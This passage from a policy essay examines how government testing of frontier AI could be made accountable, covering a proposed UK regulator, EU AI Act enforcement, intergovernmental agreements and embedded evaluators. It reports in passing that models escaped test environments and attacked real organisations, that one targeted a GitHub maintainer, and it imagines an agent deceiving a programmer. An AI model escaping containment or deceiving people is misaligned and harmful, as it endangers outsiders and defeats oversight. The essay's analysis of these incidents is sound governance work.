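| Central banks and SWIFT | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| AISI and American developers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Canada and OpenAI | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
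| CAISI and DeepSeek | Partly | None needed | Yes | No | No | No |

Oversight can score high on accountability and still fail to achieve its aim. Britain was the most accountable overseer here, but Huawei did not fix the way it made software.

Some of the scores are debatable. Britain gets a "yes" for consequences in the Huawei case because criticism from Parliament's intelligence committee led the government to create the Oversight Board, but ministers arguably chose the mildest reform on offer. Among SWIFT's overseers, only the European Central Bank had to defend itself before a body that could judge it, and the bank rejected the main request. AISI suffered bad publicity after July, which counts as a consequence under Bovens' definition, but it decided for itself which tests to pause.

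AISI scores "no" on third-party remedy, which may be harsh because an injured programmer could try to sue in Britain, though nobody knows whether the claim would succeed. OpenAI could answer Canada's ministers in meetings and by letter, but the Canadian institute has not announced how the company could respond to its review. Canada scores "partly" on terms because the minister published OpenAI's promises but not what the institute would be allowed to see.

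CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek because it could download the models. It gets a "partly" for mandate because the commerce secretary publicly stated its tasks. It gets a "no" for right of reply because DeepSeek could request a correction under the Information Quality Act only after the report was published.

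## What would make this oversight accountable?

Most reform proposals would give governments more power over AI developers. That alone would not make governments accountable, but a law that grants a power usually also limits it and lets companies challenge its use in court. Other proposals would leave governments' powers unchanged and require overseers to explain what they already do.

### A British regulator

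According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2026 proposal went beyond compulsory access and called for a dedicated regulator that could also set conditions for a model's release and intervene when it identified harm. Such a regulator could act on dangers that AISI can only report, and the statute creating it would give MPs and judges a standard for assessing its conduct.

Under the *Lotus* rule, the regulator could punish a Californian developer only through its British business, for example by banning sales of an untested model. It could not force tests in California. In the earlier decision rule, a statute makes the loss from refusing almost certain, so p is close to 1, but it limits L to the value of the company's British business. With the earlier values of 2 for B and 8 for C, the developer would cooperate if that business were worth more than 6. If the US government objected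 and C rose to 18, that threshold would rise to 16.

A ban on selling untested models could also miss important ones. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so a ban would not have given AISI access to it. Parliament could instead require any developer with British customers to submit all its most capable models, but if a developer refused, those customers could lose products that are safe.

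Neither version would protect Britain from a dangerous model used abroad. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie sees some merit in this objection, since a virus designed with a banned American model could spread to Britain. He still favours a regulator, partly because it would strengthen Britain's position in negotiations with companies and other countries.

Supporters of legislation disagree about whether AISI should hold the powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued that AISI should be established in law and independent of ministers, but should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. The paper's model was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data and leaves enforcement to another body. This arrangement would stop ministers from rewriting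 AISI's remit at will, but developers could still ignore its findings.

Ritchie would create a separate regulator and strictly limit what AISI could tell it, so that developers could still speak openly to AISI. He points out that Britain solved a similar problem in financial services. But if a developer ignored a serious warning, those limits might prevent AISI from alerting the only body able to intervene. The law would therefore need an exception for serious dangers, and developers would consider that exception when deciding what to show AISI.

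Ritchie also doubts that companies will stay candid voluntarily. If AISI warns a company about a risk and the company releases the model anyway, a victim may find it easier to sue for negligence. As models become more dangerous, companies may prefer not to receive such warnings.

The British government has been slow to legislate. In 2024 it was drafting a bill that would reportedly have made companies' safety commitments binding and AISI more independent. When an MP asked about statutory powers for AISI in July 2025, a minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI at the point of use, according to UK Parliament.

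Narayan had earlier only declined to rule out legislation, but in October 2026 he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, he planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

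Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to prohibit AI systems capable of overpowering human authorities. It had no government backing and was unlikely to get far, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

### The EU's law in practice

The EU already has much of what British campaigners want. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a large-scale risk. Under Article 93, it can order changes and, in the most extreme case, take a model off the European market.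 Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law also constrains the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires every request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators can get the same access as the developer's own employees, including to source code and trained parameters. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, which helps keep the tests secret.

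If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who lacks independence. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents cited in them. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

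American developers dealing with the Commission therefore have published rules, a right of reply and access to a court. The procedure gives other people much less. A company that builds products on a model can complain about the model's developer, and the Commission must hear the company's views before closing a case its complaint started. The GitHub maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted would apparently have no equivalent right. Because the Act regulates developers, it also would not make AISI answer for its part in that incident.

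The Commission's first big case may concern the summer's other incidents, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI left their test environments and attacked real organisations. In October it asked both companies what had happened and whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received their replies on November 24. An incomplete or misleading reply can itself lead to a fine, which Canada's AI minister could not threaten when he questioned OpenAI.

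On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its new powers, the Commission had used only the mildest of them against the two companies.

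The Act may not cover what happened, because it has exemptions for research and, some lawyers argue, applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. If the lawyers are right, the EU's compulsory powers take effect only at roughly the point when AISI's voluntary testing ends, and the EU would still depend on goodwill for much of what it learns before release.

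The Commission has a much larger market behind it than a British regulator would, but it cannot enforce the Act inside California either. It also has few specialists. Christoph cites a recommendation that the team supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 people by 2030. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a fine could start a trade dispute.

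Compliance might also change little about the models themselves. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, discuss the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and produce extra paperwork only for Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which makes separate versions expensive. Schwab and colleagues found no binding evaluation duty on developers in any jurisdiction they sampled outside the EU, so the evidence on this question is mostly European.

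### Agreements between governments

An agreement with Washington would more directly address the interruption of AISI's access in September 2026. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that governments should negotiate access guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who made the recommendation, were mainly concerned that British networks could lose the models they relied on, as users did in June. The same reasoning applies to testing, because a promise from Anthropic offers little assurance if the US government can forbid the company to keep it.

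A useful guarantee might give AISI access within a fixed number of days after American agencies get it, and require written reasons for any suspension. Britain would not need powers in California, because the host government would have consented. But the United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which is already its main reason to limit access, and Britain could not force it to honour the agreement.

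A written guarantee could still discourage withdrawal, since other allies would see the United States break a promise. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation, where the possibility of the United States denying others its GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. American officials who want allies to keep buying American models therefore have a reason to make their promises believable.

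Governments could also recognise one another's tests, as the United States and the EU already do with inspections of many drug factories. For AI, this would address Nick Clegg's complaint that companies cannot go through a separate procedure in every country, and would mean fewer organisations handled each unreleased model. But every country would inherit the first tester's mistakes, as many aviation authorities did when they relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. Britain and the United States could reduce this risk by sharing routine results and keeping the right to repeat the most important tests.

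The governments could also agree to review serious incidents jointly, as regulators from several countries did after the 737 MAX crashes. A joint team could have questioned both AISI and Anthropic about the July incident without letting either decide what the team examined. The governments should agree on the team's remit before anyone knows which of them an incident will embarrass.

Europe, Canada and Britain may start working together more closely without the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said in September that she wanted to work with countries such as Canada and Britain on model evaluation, verification and early warning, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). They could pool staff and results, but would still need American cooperation to review what happens inside an American laboratory.

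### Shared bodies

The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is developing common test methods and documentation standards. These would make it easier for institutes to check each other's results, which is a form of peer accountability. But common methods do not give the network power over developers or oblige an institute to explain a test that went wrong.

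In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a more ambitious body, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* that the board would evaluate models before release.

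On September 22, Canada and 19 other countries urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models reached certain capabilities. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump rejected international control of AI the same day. According to Global News (2026), Solomon said on December 3 that the board had become more urgent but did not confirm that it would be set up.

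The Financial Stability Board is an odd model for a body that tests products, because it coordinates the national authorities that supervise banks rather than supervising banks itself. By its own account, its decisions are not legally binding, and it relies on moral suasion and peer pressure. That can work in finance because its members have legal power over banks at home. Most governments have no comparable power over the leading AI developers, which are concentrated in the United States and China.

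A technology stability board without the United States could compare results and recommend standards, but it could not obtain an unreleased American model if Washington objected. If the United States joined, it might be able to block decisions it disliked. The Financial Stability Board, for example, decides by consensus, according to its *Organisational Structure and Governance*.

The Financial Stability Board's peer reviews would be more useful to copy. Members agree to periodic reviews by other members, and the board publishes reports and answers to the leaders of the G20. Similar reviews for AI could examine whether AISI contains its models safely and whether CAISI treats foreign developers fairly. The reviewers would need no power over any company, but the governments would have to accept public criticism.

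### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes these promises as a response to public and political pressure.

Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six staff from METR, the nonprofit that AISI had asked to investigate its July incident, received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

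OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) reports that the company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Unlike a tester who only sends questions to a model, an evaluator inside a company may be able to see how staff respond to a warning. Private evaluators also avoid some of the objections to oversight by foreign governments. METR is American and cannot regulate anyone, so the US government has less reason to fear that its findings will become foreign regulation. If METR publishes a thorough report, several countries can use it without each demanding its own test.

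The companies still decide whom to admit and on what terms, and Kalkar and colleagues write that tensions over publication have already arisen. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that bank regulators keep inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority that can act on their findings, and the banks cannot end the arrangement.

METR also has no mandate from any parliament, and Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not cover it. If it found a flaw that threatened British hospitals, it might well warn them, but it would have no public duty to. Governments that rely entirely on private evaluators would get more evidence about developers, but they would not gain a public body that has to answer for how it uses that evidence.

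American states are beginning to make independent audits a legal duty. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo them annually from 2028. California will officially recognise qualified evaluators, but does not require any developer to use one. The Illinois duty does not depend on a foreign government's ability to enforce its law in the United States, but it does not guarantee that AISI or the Commission will see the full audit.

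### Steps that need no new law

AISI could improve its own accountability without waiting for Parliament or Washington. It could:

- publish the standard terms of its tests, including who contains the model and who compensates an outsider for harm
- keep a log of every request, showing when it asked for a model and whether anyone refused or delayed access
- let the developer correct factual errors before publication, while keeping control of the conclusions
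- publish its findings by a fixed deadline, or say that it is withholding them and explain why
- accept an outside reviewer whom neither AISI nor the developer chooses.

Britain has a precedent for the reviewer. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a lawyer who can read secret material, and ministers must put the reviewer's reports before Parliament. A reviewer of AISI could start work without a statute if ministers promised access and publication, though a later minister could withdraw both.

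Suppose AISI asks a Californian developer for a model 22 days before its release, which is how long SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. The events and deadlines in this example are invented.

| Day | Event | What AISI does under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AISI requests the model | Records the request and applies its published terms |
| 2 | The White House asks the developer to wait | Logs the delay and tells a parliamentary committee in confidence |
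| 7 | Access begins | Confirms that it is responsible for containing the model |
| 12 | An agent sends a deceptive message to a real programmer | Stops the test and alerts the programmer and the reviewer |
| 15 | Testing ends | Gives the developer three days to correct factual errors |
| 18 | The developer corrects a score and disputes a conclusion | Corrects the score and records the disagreement |
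| 22 | The developer releases the model | Publishes the log entry |
| 52 | The publication deadline arrives | Publishes its findings |

Within days, MPs would learn about the White House's request from AISI rather than from a leak. The log would also show that AISI had only eight days between first access and the end of testing, which readers need to know to judge a finding that the model was safe. The programmer would know whom to ask for compensation. AISI could not spend weeks negotiating what the reviewer may investigate.

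The right of reply needs a short deadline. If AISI copied the EU's 21-day minimum, it would have to send its findings on day 1 to finish before release, but it wouldn't receive the model until day 7. Three days is enough to correct a score but probably not to repeat a test, so a developer with a serious objection should be able to publish its reply beside AISI's report.

The 30 days between release and publication could leave users unaware of a known weakness, but immediate publication might help attackers exploit it before the developer had fixed it. AISI could publish a short warning on release day and the technical details later. The reviewer would check whether any further delay was justified.

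Even with these steps, the developer could release the model without fixing anything, and the White House could block the next test. A developer that disliked the log could also stop cooperating. The log would then record its refusal, which would embarrass a company that advertises its commitment to safety, but a company that cared more about its relations with Washington might accept the embarrassment.
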